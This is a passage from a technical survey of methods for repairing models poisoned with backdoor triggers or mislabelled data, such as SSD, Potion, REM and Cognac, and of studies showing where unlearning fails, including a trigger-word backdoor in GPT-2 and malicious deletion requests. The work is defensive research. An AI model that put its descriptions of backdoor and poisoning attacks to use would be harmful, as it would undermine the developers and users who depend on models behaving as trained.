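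Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same principle to machine-learning models. If a house's price were a sum of fixed amounts for its features, a developer could work out the price of one house from the model's prices for other, randomly chosen houses. An attacker who had changed the model's price for that one house would gain nothing. The random houses must resemble typical houses, because a model that is accurate on average is probably right about those.

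Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the same input, would be less safe. It can protect against small changes to an input, but a backdoor can make the model answer wrongly for all the nearby inputs too, and the wrong answer then wins the vote.

The proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues cover three kinds of function:

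- **Fourier-heavy functions** give yes-or-no answers that a few simple patterns in the input largely determine. Examples include functions that depend on only a few of the input's features and decision trees with few levels. For these, the method produces a complete clean model.
- **Nearly linear functions** add up the features, each with its own weight. The method corrects the model's answer for one input at a time.
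- **Nearly polynomial functions** also allow products of features. Here, too, the method corrects one answer at a time.

These conditions apply to the real relationship between inputs and correct answers, so an attacker can't break them by changing the model. But the developer has to know that the relationship meets them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. The method must also take less work than training a new model, since otherwise the developer could train one instead.

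For the functions covered, the repaired model gives essentially the same answers whether or not the original contained a backdoor. It is accurate on average but may still be wrong on some inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues designed their method for dishonest suppliers, such as a company that sells a tax authority a fraud-detection model that secretly clears the company's own customers. Because the method uses only the model's answers, it could also work on a backdoor that came from poisoned data. It is hard to apply to the kind of question a chatbot answers, however. The sum x + y can be calculated from the sums of other numbers, but no known rule derives one drug's side effects from a model's answers about randomly chosen other drugs.

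## Unlearning from a small known part of the pollution

An unlearning method can remove the effect of polluted items it isn't given if they changed the same parameters as the items it is given. In the CIFAR-10 test where Goel and colleagues put white pixels on 500 images, the network learned from all 500 to connect those pixels with one class. A developer who knows of only 50 can look for the parameters that encode this connection and weaken them, which should break the connection for the other 450 as well. Knowing of 50 random labelling mistakes doesn't help remove the effect of the others in this way, because each mistake may have changed different parameters.

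### Shrinking the parameters that the poison uses

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) proposed Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. They designed it for cases where all the data to be deleted is known. In one test, they used it to make an image classifier forget a whole class. The classifier's accuracy on that class fell from 82.3% to 1.8%, while its accuracy on the other classes stayed about the same.

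The method begins by estimating how important each parameter is to a set of items S:

Iᵢ(S) = the average over S of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)².

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives item x its label y. The derivative measures how much a small change in parameter θᵢ would affect that probability. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

SSD calculates the importance of every parameter to the deletion set Dₑ and to the training set D. If the ratio Iᵢ(Dₑ) / Iᵢ(D) is above a threshold t, it shrinks the parameter:

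θᵢ → θᵢ × min(λ Iᵢ(D) / Iᵢ(Dₑ), 1).

It leaves all other parameters unchanged. The constant λ controls how strongly the selected parameters shrink. The papers use α for the threshold, but here α stands for the discovery share.

The table works through three invented parameters with t = 10 and λ = 1.

| Parameter | Old value | Importance to training set | Importance to deletion set | Ratio | New value |
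|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.50 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.019 |
| C | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 | −0.04 |

Parameter A matters about equally for ordinary and marked images, so it keeps its value. Parameter B matters almost only for marked images, so it shrinks nearly to zero. Parameter C is a borderline case, and a threshold of 20 would have left it unchanged.

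A parameter's importance to the deletion set is an average, so 50 randomly chosen marked images give roughly the same estimate as all 500. The undiscovered images are still in the training set, but they barely affect the comparison. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and parameter B has an importance of 0.80 to each poisoned image, those images contribute only 0.008 to the average over the whole set. SSD also does no further training, so the model can't relearn the backdoor from the undiscovered images.

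Clean images in the deletion set are a bigger problem. In this example, parameter B would have an importance of only about 0.002 for them. If half the deletion set were clean, B's ratio would drop from 80 to 40, and B would still stand out. If 98.5% were clean, as with Telltale's flags in the running example, the ratio would be about 1.4 and SSD would leave B unchanged. A developer using SSD therefore needs people to confirm the flagged items first.

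### What happened in the benchmark

Goel and colleagues compared SSD and retraining with three other methods. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the data outside the deletion set. Bad Teacher pushes the model's answers on the deletion set towards those of an untrained network, while keeping its other answers the same. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model away from its original answers on the deletion set and preserving its behaviour on everything else.

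SSD restored the right answers on marked images even when the deletion set contained only 10% of the poisoned images. None of the other methods worked well on either CIFAR dataset when the set contained 80% or less. Like retraining, the other three train the model on the remaining data, so it keeps learning from the undiscovered poison.

SCRUB also did well on the lymph-node scans when few of the polluted images were known. These scans have only two possible labels, so moving the model away from the wrong label moves it toward the right one, which isn't the case with ten or a hundred classes.

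SSD succeeded, but it also substantially reduced accuracy on images without the mark, by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (from 90.5%) and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 (from 73.8%). On CIFAR-10, that is about 89 more mistakes per thousand unmarked images, even though the fault being repaired affects only marked ones. The other methods barely changed accuracy on unmarked images.

SSD gave no improvement when the pollution consisted of swapped labels, such as cats labelled as dogs, whatever share of it had been discovered. It also lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points on CIFAR-100.

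Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few parameters, while the confusion caused by swapping two classes' labels is spread over many. They plotted the importance ratios for both kinds of pollution. A few parameters had ratios of up to about 800 with the backdoor, but none reached 200 with swapped labels. This fits their explanation, since a network needs most of the same parameters to recognise a cat whether it then answers "cat" or "dog". The amount of pollution can't fully explain the difference, because on CIFAR-100 they polluted 1% of the data in both tests.

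A successful repair can also help detect polluted data. After SSD, the model gave most of the poisoned training images their true labels, including those outside the deletion set. A developer could run the repaired model over the training set and have people check the images where its prediction differs from the label. Some of these mismatches would be ordinary mistakes by the model, but people would have far fewer images to check than the full dataset.

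### Choosing settings when most of the harm is hidden

SSD's results depend heavily on t and λ. If the threshold is too high, the backdoor survives, and if it is too low, the model loses useful abilities. An experimenter can try many settings and test each repaired model on new images with the trigger, but a developer may not know the trigger or have correct labels for the deletion set.

Goel and colleagues therefore scored each setting on two equally weighted things a developer can measure: accuracy on a validation set and the share of the deletion set on which the model's answer changes.

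Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup identify a flaw in this score. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the marked images already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so their labels are correct, and changing the model's answers on them requires damaging it. With equal weight on changed answers and validation accuracy, changing that last tenth would offset a loss of up to 10 points in accuracy, slightly more than the observed loss of 8.9. On CIFAR-100, though, only about 1% of the marked images had correct labels, enough to offset a loss of about 1 point. The actual loss was 3.3 points, so the flaw is probably only part of the explanation.

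Accuracy on the remaining training data is a misleading measure too. Suppose the 49,950 remaining images include 450 undiscovered marked ones. After a perfect repair, the model would give about 405 of these their true labels. The developer would count those as new errors, so measured accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points.

Potion, the method that Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup propose, uses a different search:

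1. Start with a threshold so high that SSD changes very little.
2. Apply SSD to the original model and measure how often the result still gives the deletion set its polluted labels.
3. If this share is still above 20% of its original level, lower the threshold a little and try again.
4. Stop as soon as it falls below 20%.

The search relies on a pattern from their experiments. As the threshold falls, the model stops predicting the polluted labels quite suddenly, and serious damage to its other abilities starts only after that. The 20% limit allows for marked images whose labels happen to be right. With the limit below 10% on CIFAR-10, the search continued until it damaged the model, and with the limit at 50% or more, it stopped before removing the backdoor.

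With SSD's original importance measure, this search alone cut the average accuracy loss from 5.7 to 3.8 points and removed slightly more of the poison.

A developer could also test the repair by holding back some confirmed items. With 50 known images, the developer could give the method 40 and check the repaired model on the other ten. If the 50 are a random sample, the ten represent the undiscovered images. But even if the repair works on all ten, it could still fail on up to about 26% of the undiscovered images (at 95% confidence), and the test can't reveal a different attack that the sample missed.

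### Starting from a single image

Potion also changes how SSD measures importance. SSD divides by a parameter's importance to the training set, so an estimate that is wrongly close to zero makes the ratio far too large. If parameter C's importance to the training set is really 0.2 but is estimated at 0.02, its ratio should be 1.5, but SSD would calculate 15 and shrink the parameter by 93%. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup suspect that such errors cause most of SSD's damage.

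Their replacement measures how much each parameter affects the length of the model's output vector, f(x):

Ωᵢ(S) = the average over S of |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θᵢ|.

The method doesn't use labels. It uses the length of the model's output, ‖f(x)‖, while an earlier version used the squared length. The derivative of the squared length is 2‖f(x)‖ times the derivative of the length, so squaring gives more weight to images with large outputs. In a simulation with random outputs, squaring made the importance values more extreme. Dropping the square cut the average loss of accuracy from 2.6 to 1.4 points in the main tests.

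In the main tests, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, retraining averaged about 41% of the corrected accuracy of a model trained without any poison. Potion averaged 93.7%, and SSD with the earlier search averaged 83.4%. Potion's score barely depended on how much of the poison had been found, and was 94.5% with a complete deletion set.

With one known poisoned image, Potion averaged 68%, compared with 18% for a model without any repair. SSD did not help. Potion's result depended on how quickly its search lowered the threshold. Steps of 1% gave 50%, steps of 10% gave 68%, and doubling the strength at every step gave 81%. This is probably because a single image can't show partial progress. The search stops as soon as the model's prediction for that image changes, even if other marked images still trigger the backdoor, and a large step overshoots that point.

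Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup then used the same settings on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, with three triggers. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, Potion scored 97% against the fixed mark and 81% against a faint wave pattern across the whole image. With only one poisoned image known, it scored 24% against the waves, compared with 14% without a repair. When the mark appeared in a random corner, Potion scored 98% with at least a tenth of the poison known, but one example wasn't enough for any method, presumably because one image shows the mark in only one corner.

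The tests on the full ImageNet dataset come closest to the pollution rate of the running example. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 100 to 1,000 poisoned ones make up between 0.008% and 0.08%. Against the fixed mark, Potion averaged 71% and retraining 40%. Against the waves, Potion averaged 68% and retraining 65%, a difference too small to make Potion worth much effort.

They left out swapped labels, reasoning that this kind of method has nothing to remove when the images share only a wrong label.

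### Swapped labels in a graph

*A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repaired the damage from swapped labels using a small known sample of them. The data were graphs, which consist of items called nodes and the links between them. For example, the nodes may be scientific papers and the links citations. A graph neural network classifies each paper using the paper's own features and those of its neighbours, so a polluted paper also affects how the network classifies the papers around it.

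Kolipaka and colleagues swapped labels between two classes, or added false links between them. Their method, Cognac, alternates between two kinds of repair. One works on the neighbours:

1. Invert the features of each known polluted node, so that every 1 becomes 0 and every 0 becomes 1.
2. Run the network again and pick out the nearby nodes whose results change most.
3. Adjust the network so that its representations of these nodes move away from the polluted nodes and towards their other neighbours.

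In a network with n layers, a node can directly affect only nodes within n links of it, so the search stays local. For an affected node v, another neighbour p and a polluted node q, the third step reduces

−log σ(z_v · z_p) − log σ(−z_v · z_q),

where z is a node's representation and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression is small when v resembles p and differs from q.

The other repair works on the labels. Cognac raises the loss on the known polluted nodes and lowers it on the rest of the data, usually taking smaller steps when raising it. Neither repair was enough by itself. On a network of computer-science authors, accuracy on the two affected classes rose from 44% to 47% with the neighbour repair, to 67% with the label repair and to 79% with both. A model trained on correct data reached 90%.

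With 5% of the pollution known, Cognac recovered most of the accuracy of that ideal model and often did better than retraining. On a graph of about 170,000 papers, it beat retraining by more than 10 points. Its side effects are less clear. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.4 to 4.5 points on two of the datasets, averaged over all the shares of pollution discovered, but by 7.5 points on the network of authors in the comparison of the two repairs.

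Cognac can repair swapped labels because it uses the links between nodes in a graph, which an ordinary image dataset lacks. Linked nodes usually belong to the same class, so an undiscovered mislabelled node has mostly correct neighbours, and the method pulls its representation towards theirs. Kolipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested Cognac mainly on graphs where linked nodes usually share a class. Web pages have links too, but a false page may link mostly to other false pages.

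### Moving the damage into spare neurons

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues looked for one method that would work on triggers, swapped labels and random mislabelling, since a developer may not know which kind of pollution a model has. They compared methods on all three, varying the share of polluted data that had been discovered across ten levels. Potion did well on triggers but failed on random mislabelling, where the wrong labels depend on parameters throughout the network and Potion keeps shrinking parameters until the model stops producing those labels. Averaged over all the tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 53% with Potion. It kept 86% accuracy when the tests were repeated with a different configuration, so its failure may partly depend on the model.

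Their own method, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), accepts that training on the remaining data will teach the model some of the pollution again. It tries to control where the model stores it:

1. **Expand.** Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the network.
2. **Remove.** Change the original part of the network until it gives at most 20% of the deletion set its polluted labels. This step uses only the deletion set and harms the model's other abilities.
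3. **Repair.** Train the enlarged network on the whole training set. Every item uses all of the original neurons but only a fifth of the new ones. Each ordinary item has its own random selection, while all known polluted items share one. Meanwhile, keep removing the polluted labels from the original part.
4. **Discard.** Delete the new neurons.

During the repair, the original part can't easily learn the polluted labels because the method keeps removing them, but the new neurons can, especially those shared by all the known polluted items. An undiscovered polluted item uses a random selection of the new neurons that includes about a fifth of the shared ones, so its label can be learned there too. Deleting the new neurons then removes what they learned.

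In a test that used a trigger, with half of the poisoned data known, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images. After five rounds of training, that share had fallen to about 10%, while the network with the extra neurons still gave the attacker's label, which suggests that the pollution had moved into the extra neurons as intended.

With 1,000 polluted images in CIFAR-10 (2%), the model repaired with REM classified 81% of the polluted training images correctly, averaged over all three kinds of pollution and all discovery shares. Retraining averaged 54%, and the unrepaired model 35%. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall. These figures are for a network with half the usual capacity, which memorises fewer errors even before repair. At full capacity, REM averaged 65%, retraining 44% and the unrepaired model 15%.

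Much simpler methods sometimes came close to REM. On a set of house-number photographs, REM averaged 85%, and gradient ascent on the deletion set alone averaged 80%. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2.6 points but took a fiftieth of the time. On CIFAR-10, it lagged much further behind.

### The results side by side

The table summarizes the main results. For Potion, the harm remaining is how far the repaired model's corrected accuracy falls below that of a model retrained without any poison. For REM, it is the share of polluted training images that the repaired model still gets wrong, including ordinary mistakes. The two measures aren't directly comparable. Results for a range of discovery shares are averages, except where the table describes them in words.

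| Method | Data and model | Pollution | Discovery share (α) | Harm remaining | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | CIFAR-10, small classifier | 1%, trigger | 0.1 to 1 | backdoor largely gone from 0.1 | 8.9 |
| SSD | CIFAR-100, larger classifier | 1%, trigger | 0.1 to 1 | backdoor largely gone from 0.1 | 3.3 |
| SSD | CIFAR-10, small classifier | 10%, swapped labels | 0.1 to 1 | all | 1.6 |
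| Potion | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both classifiers | 0.2% to 2%, trigger | 0.1 to 1 | 6% | 1.4 |
| Potion | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both classifiers | 0.2% to 2%, trigger | one image | 32% | 1.3 |
| Potion | ImageNet, vision transformer | up to 0.08%, trigger | 0.1 to 1 | 29% | 0.4 |
| Cognac | Two graphs, graph network | swapped labels or false links | from 0.05 | minority of the lost accuracy | 0.4 to 4.5 |
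| REM | CIFAR-10, half-capacity classifier | 2%, three kinds | 0.1 to 1 | 19% | none |
| REM | CIFAR-10, full-capacity classifier | 2%, three kinds | 0.1 to 1 | 35% | none |

A small random sample of the poisoned data can therefore be enough to remove most of a backdoor that uses a fixed trigger, with acceptable side effects. For mislabelled images, there is less evidence and the repair is less complete.

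### From image classifiers to language models

These experiments all used classifiers of images or graph nodes. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Rezaei and colleagues that tested whether unlearning can restore what a language model knew before polluted data changed it, but it didn't separate its results by the share of the polluted data that had been discovered.

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor resembles the white pixels because every poisoned document teaches the same response to the same phrase. If Potion's results carried over, unlearning with the 89 confirmed documents in the running example might remove most of such a backdoor, whereas retraining without them would not. False claims about vaccines are probably more like swapped labels. A model uses much of the same knowledge to write true and false sentences about vaccines, so there may be no small group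 of parameters to shrink.

Computing requirements are another obstacle. SSD and Potion have to calculate gradients over the training set, and Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues couldn't run Potion on their vision transformer because it needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on their processor. On CIFAR-10, REM took about 11% as long as the original training, but that training went through the images 40 times, so a few more passes added relatively little time. A language model's training may include only one pass, so a full repair pass could take nearly as much computation as training the model again. The developer would have to repair the model with a sample of the text, and the tests on images don't show how large that sample must be.

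## Where unlearning fails to remove the damage

Most of the successes with a partial list involved a fixed trigger on an image, and the experimenters judged each repair by the model's answers. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods, and none did as well as retraining. Their task looks easier in one respect, because the deletion set contained every poisoned item and no clean ones. But they used other kinds of poison, also tested a language model, and measured success differently.

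### Eight methods with a complete list

The image model was ResNet-18, a widely used network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes. The language model was a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned for ten passes on 25,000 film reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Between about 1.4% and 2.5% of the training items were poisoned.

Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, a limit Pawelczyk and colleagues call generous. For the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model that would cost $17 million to retrain, 10% would be about $1.7 million.

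Their indiscriminate attack lowered the image model's accuracy on all kinds of pictures. They put no limit on how much a poisoned image could change, which they concede may be unrealistic. Their Gaussian attack adds random noise to some training items and does no noticeable harm, but leaves a trace they can measure afterwards. The table shows results for the image model, with 1,250 poisoned images in the indiscriminate test and 750 in the Gaussian one. Complete removal would bring the trace down to 1%. A dash marks a result without a published number.

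| Repair | Accuracy after indiscriminate attack | Gaussian trace | Accuracy in Gaussian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 2.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 86.7% | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers only | 63.8% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Restarting the last three layers from scratch | 43.3% | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning with random noise in each step | 10% | 1.5% | 87.3% |
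| Gradient ascent on the deletion set | 10% | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| NegGrad+ (ascent combined with fine-tuning) | 10% | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% | – | – |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 1% | 89.9% |

Plain fine-tuning recovered about 87% of the accuracy lost to the indiscriminate attack but left the Gaussian trace unchanged. Adding noise to the fine-tuning removed most of the trace, but after the indiscriminate attack it left the model with only chance accuracy on the ten classes. SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the indiscriminate attack, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it failed completely against that attack.

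The targeted attack was Witches' Brew, which is designed to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph. It worked for only about 30% of the photographs tried, so the test of unlearning uses only those. The methods that fine-tune or restart layers kept the model accurate but hardly weakened the attack. Gradient ascent weakened it somewhat but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

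The backdoor in GPT-2 had a single-word trigger that occurs in 355 of the training reviews. None of the methods tried on GPT-2 removed it. Restarting the last layers reduced the Gaussian trace when GPT-2 only had to choose between two labels. The same method failed when GPT-2 had to write its answer as text, probably because restarting those layers ruined the model's ability to write.

### The Gaussian measure

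To measure the trace, the experimenters add random noise ξ to a training image x, with a separate draw for every image, and keep a record of it. The noise has a standard deviation of ε in each colour value. After training, they take the original image without the noise and calculate g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image's colour values instead of the model's parameters. The score for that image is

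I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖).

Here ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and ξ, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the noise had no influence on the model, g is independent of ξ, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that trained on the noisy image tends to have a lower loss in the direction of the noise, so g tends to point the opposite way and the mean score moves away from 0.

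In one test with 750 noisy images, the mean score was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after fine-tuning with noise. With no influence left, an average of 750 independent scores would normally fall within about 0.07 of zero, so the influence clearly remained, at about two-thirds of its original level. The score is weak evidence for a single image. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of images with fresh noise, it recognised only 2.8% of the poisoned images before unlearning (the figure in the table).

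Researchers more often check unlearning with a membership test, which classifies an item as training data if the model's loss on it is low. But a good model also has a low loss on many pictures of dogs it has never seen. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the standard test identified hardly any training images even before unlearning, so a method can pass without having removed anything. The Gaussian noise is a better marker because it is unique to one training image, so the model can't have learned it from similar pictures.

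The measure has limits for a developer with polluted data. Someone must add the noise and record it before training, so the measure can test an unlearning method in advance but can't detect an attacker's poison in a finished model. It also detects influence that does no harm, so a repaired model with a trace of 2.8% may answer every question as well as a retrained one.

### Why the methods failed

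One of the two explanations Pawelczyk and colleagues offer is that a method using little computation may not change the model's parameters enough. In a simple classifier, removing 384 poisoned images required a much larger change to the parameters than removing 384 random clean ones. This can't be the whole reason, because more computation didn't help some methods. For example, restarting the last layers left the same Gaussian trace after ten passes as after six.

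Their other explanation is that fine-tuning on clean data moves the weights in a different direction from the one that would undo the poison. Suppose the poison has changed a weight that responds only to white pixels in a corner, and no clean image has white pixels there. Changing that weight has no effect on the loss for clean images, so fine-tuning on them leaves it alone however long it runs, apart from the slight shrinking that many training algorithms apply to all weights. In an artificial regression problem, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that training steps on clean data were almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison.

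That experiment used indiscriminate poison, the kind that fine-tuning repaired best in the real image network. The explanation fits the GPT-2 backdoor better. The deletion set included all 355 training reviews with the trigger word, so the remaining reviews contained nothing to correct the model's response to that word.

### Uneven results on ordinary attacks

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods, including two forms of retraining, on more familiar kinds of pollution. It also used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 and gave the methods every polluted item. In the backdoor test, a small patch marked 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. All but five methods reduced the attack success rate to a low level and kept the model accurate. Four of the five came from a 2023 unlearning competition, and of these, three left the rate high and one left it at 35%. The fifth method wrecked the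 model.

The methods ranked differently when labels were swapped, and the ranking also changed with the amount of pollution. With 2,500 mislabelled images, several methods restored accuracy on new images, but the model still gave many of the polluted training images their false labels. Others, including SSD, removed the false labels but lowered general accuracy. A fine-tuning method that pushes many parameters towards zero left most of the false labels at 2,500 mislabelled images but had the best overall balance at 5,000.

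Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, so some of the failures may come from poor settings. But a developer who couldn't measure the harm would have little basis for choosing better ones, and might well use the published settings too.

Other tests help explain when SSD works. SSD came close to the retrained model when the deletion set was one whole class of CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell from 93.2% to 50.1% when the set was 1,000 random clean images from all classes, because random images share no distinctive parameters for SSD to shrink.

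### Raising the loss too far

Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent on the deletion set, often alternating it with ordinary training on the remaining data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) argues that these methods fail when the deleted data resembles the remaining data.

Suppose a developer deletes 1,000 randomly chosen, correctly labelled images and retrains. The new model has never seen them, so its accuracy on them should be about the same as on any other new images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, for a deletion set F, the chance that the two accuracies differ by at least ε is no more than

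2 exp(−2|F|ε²).

With 1,000 images, the chance of a gap of five points or more is under 1.4%. If the retrained model is 90% accurate, a method that lowers accuracy on the deleted images to 40% has overshot the model it was meant to match, and the damage spreads to similar images.

A model with one weight shows how far off the result can be. Suppose 1,000 identical examples all push the weight up, while a penalty on large weights pulls it back. Deleting ten of them and retraining leaves the weight where it was, because the average loss is the same over 990 identical examples as over 1,000. The combined method instead minimises the average loss on the 990 minus the average loss on the ten. These averages cancel, so only the penalty remains, and it drives the weight to zero. Every step takes the model further from the retrained one, so stopping early only limits the error.

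Further training may not undo the damage. In another example, four positive examples lie at the same point and the developer wants to remove two. Raising the loss on those two while lowering it on the other two cancels exactly, as if the developer had removed all four. The model settles on a boundary that misclassifies the two the developer wanted to keep, and small training steps can't move it back to the better solution.

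Tests on CIFAR-10 compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either changed the model very little or broke it. In some runs the model seemed to forget a set of ten random images, but a developer would have needed a retrained model to know which learning rate to use and when to stop.

The argument applies less directly to mislabelled data. If an image of a ship is labelled "horse", a retrained model wouldn't classify it as one, so raising the loss on that label at first moves the model in the right direction. The argument applies fully to poison with correct labels, such as the Gaussian images, where gradient ascent cut accuracy to 62.1%. Thota and Nilizadeh limited such damage in their summarisation models by stopping early, but some of the polluted behaviour remained.

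### Why the studies disagree

Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference from SSD's earlier successes to their own attacks being more adversarial. The kind of attack does seem to matter most. The table compares the results by what the polluted items have in common.

| Pollution | What the items share | Unlearning with the full list | Unlearning with a partial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on images | The patch and the false label | Most methods worked | SSD and Potion worked |
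| Swapped labels on images | The two confused classes | Mixed | SSD failed |
| Witches' Brew | An effect on one chosen photograph | No method without a large loss of accuracy | Not tested |
| Gaussian noise | Nothing | No method removed all of it | Not tested |
| Trigger word in reviews | The word and the false answer | No method worked | Not tested |

Gaussian noise is different in every image, so SSD and Potion have no common feature to work from. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried many settings of SSD on it without success, which contradicts the broad claim that SSD reliably removes poison. But their image tests didn't include a visible trigger, so they don't contradict the narrower claim that SSD can remove a fixed trigger from an image classifier. They reported no results for SSD on GPT-2.

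The measures also differ. Goel and colleagues measured whether the model gives the right answer when the trigger is present, and a model can do so and still keep a measurable trace of the poison. A developer who wants to stop an attack needs the right answers, but someone legally required to remove a person's data may also need to remove the trace.

Contrary to the usual case for unlearning, retraining looks like the better choice against Witches' Brew. In the *Δ-Influence* tests on CIFAR-10, retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack even though the search had found only a fifth of the poison. In a separate study, unlearning methods couldn't stop it without unacceptable tradeoffs, even with a complete list of the poison. The two studies used different settings, so this comparison is tentative.

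The GPT-2 result is the most relevant to the running example, because a trigger word in text is much closer to the gibberish backdoor than a patch on a photograph is. Fine-tuning and gradient ascent failed on GPT-2 even with a full list of the poisoned examples. It is still unknown whether SSD or Potion would succeed.

### Influence and behaviour

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction as Bogen and colleagues between removing the influence of training data and changing a model's behaviour. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and they object to evaluations that count a model's failure to answer as proof that it has forgotten.

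Poisoning is one of Yoon and colleagues' main examples. An attacker who plants 250 documents wants the model to respond to a trigger, not to recite the documents. A developer who finds that the model can't reproduce them still doesn't know whether the backdoor is gone, because the model may have learned the response without memorising any single document. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing whether the attack still works, and testing the model on new tasks that would reveal any ability it gained from the deleted data.

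Their definition of unlearning works poorly when only some of the polluted items are known. A model retrained without the known items could still learn the backdoor from the rest, so a method that matched that model perfectly could keep the backdoor too. Potion's repair from a single image goes far beyond removing that image's influence, so by this definition it changes a behaviour and isn't unlearning. The developer may not care what the repair is called, but loses a way to check it, because the retrained model is no longer the right comparison.

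### Whether the damage can come back

A repair that only suppresses a behaviour may not last. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which a little more fine-tuning, or just storing a language model's parameters at lower precision, restored content the model had apparently forgotten. Circuit breaking had the same weakness in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

These tests concerned knowledge, not backdoors. The experiments with SSD, Potion and REM measured attacks after the repair, but their results don't show what happens if the developer then trains the model on new data. SSD doesn't necessarily shrink a trigger's parameters to zero, so later training could enlarge them again. If the developer reuses the original dataset, the undiscovered poison in it could also teach the model the backdoor again.

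Small changes to an input can also reveal what unlearning has missed. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, took images that a model had supposedly forgotten and altered them too slightly for a person to notice. For more than 7% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images, the unlearned model still recognised altered copies that a retrained model didn't. They also prove that such disagreements can occur even when a method is mathematically certified to make the unlearned and retrained models statistically similar. One of the proofs assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs, so it may overstate the problem for models that agree on nearly everything.

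Hsu and colleagues studied privacy, but a backdoor could leave the same kind of remnant. A repaired model might ignore the exact patch in the deletion set and still respond to one that is slightly larger or paler. Their remedy is to train the model further, penalising it for recognising altered copies of the deleted items.

### Deletion requests as an attack

An unlearning system also gives outsiders a new way to do harm. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, found that unlearning no more than 1% of the training set could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 50%. Automatic detectors had rated the unlearned data as benign, and it had indeed helped the model during training. Hsu and colleagues mention other studies in which malicious requests slowed unlearning or left the model easier to fool.

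Someone could also report accurate documents as false so that a developer removes them. The developer has more freedom here than with a privacy request, because no law requires it to delete a page just because a stranger calls it wrong. It can check the claim first, as the administrator of a KARMA spam filter does with user reports. It can also apply the deletion to a copy of the model and compare the copy's accuracy with the original's before releasing it to users. These checks take time, and a developer is most likely to skip them when hurrying to respond to an attack.

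### When a partial repair is worth having

Defenders of unlearning can reply that a partial repair is useful when a perfect one isn't available. With 1,250 poisoned images, two passes of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.5%, using about 2% of the original computation. A hospital with a damaged model would welcome that improvement while it waited for a replacement. Pawelczyk and colleagues accept that the methods show some promise but conclude that their benefit over retraining is currently limited.

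A partial repair is less useful against backdoors, because an attacker can try again. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 97% to 30%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts still has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A partial repair can also leave users worse off if the developer assumes it is complete and drops other precautions, such as checking the model's outputs.

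A second reply is that retraining may not be possible. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may lack the computing power, the original training procedure or records of where the data came from. They say the developer should then compare the repaired model with the best available substitute and state which substitute was used. This might be a copy saved before the polluted data entered training, or a smaller model retrained without that data. Missing data also limits the choice of repair, since fine-tuning, SCRUB and REM all need the remaining training items.

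### What a developer would have to measure

Before trusting a repaired model, a developer would need to know how often the attack still works on new inputs, including altered versions of the trigger. Measuring this takes many tests. Only 58 of the film reviews in Pawelczyk and colleagues' test set contain their trigger word. If a repaired model judged all 58 correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence).

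The developer would also have to check the model's other abilities, including on small languages and rare subjects, where an average score hides the loss. It would then have to train the model further, as it expects to in normal use, and test for the attack again. Comparing the model with a clean reference model would help separate damage from ordinary mistakes. Li and colleagues found that even retraining left an apparent attack success rate of about 10%, because a tenth of the test images actually belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

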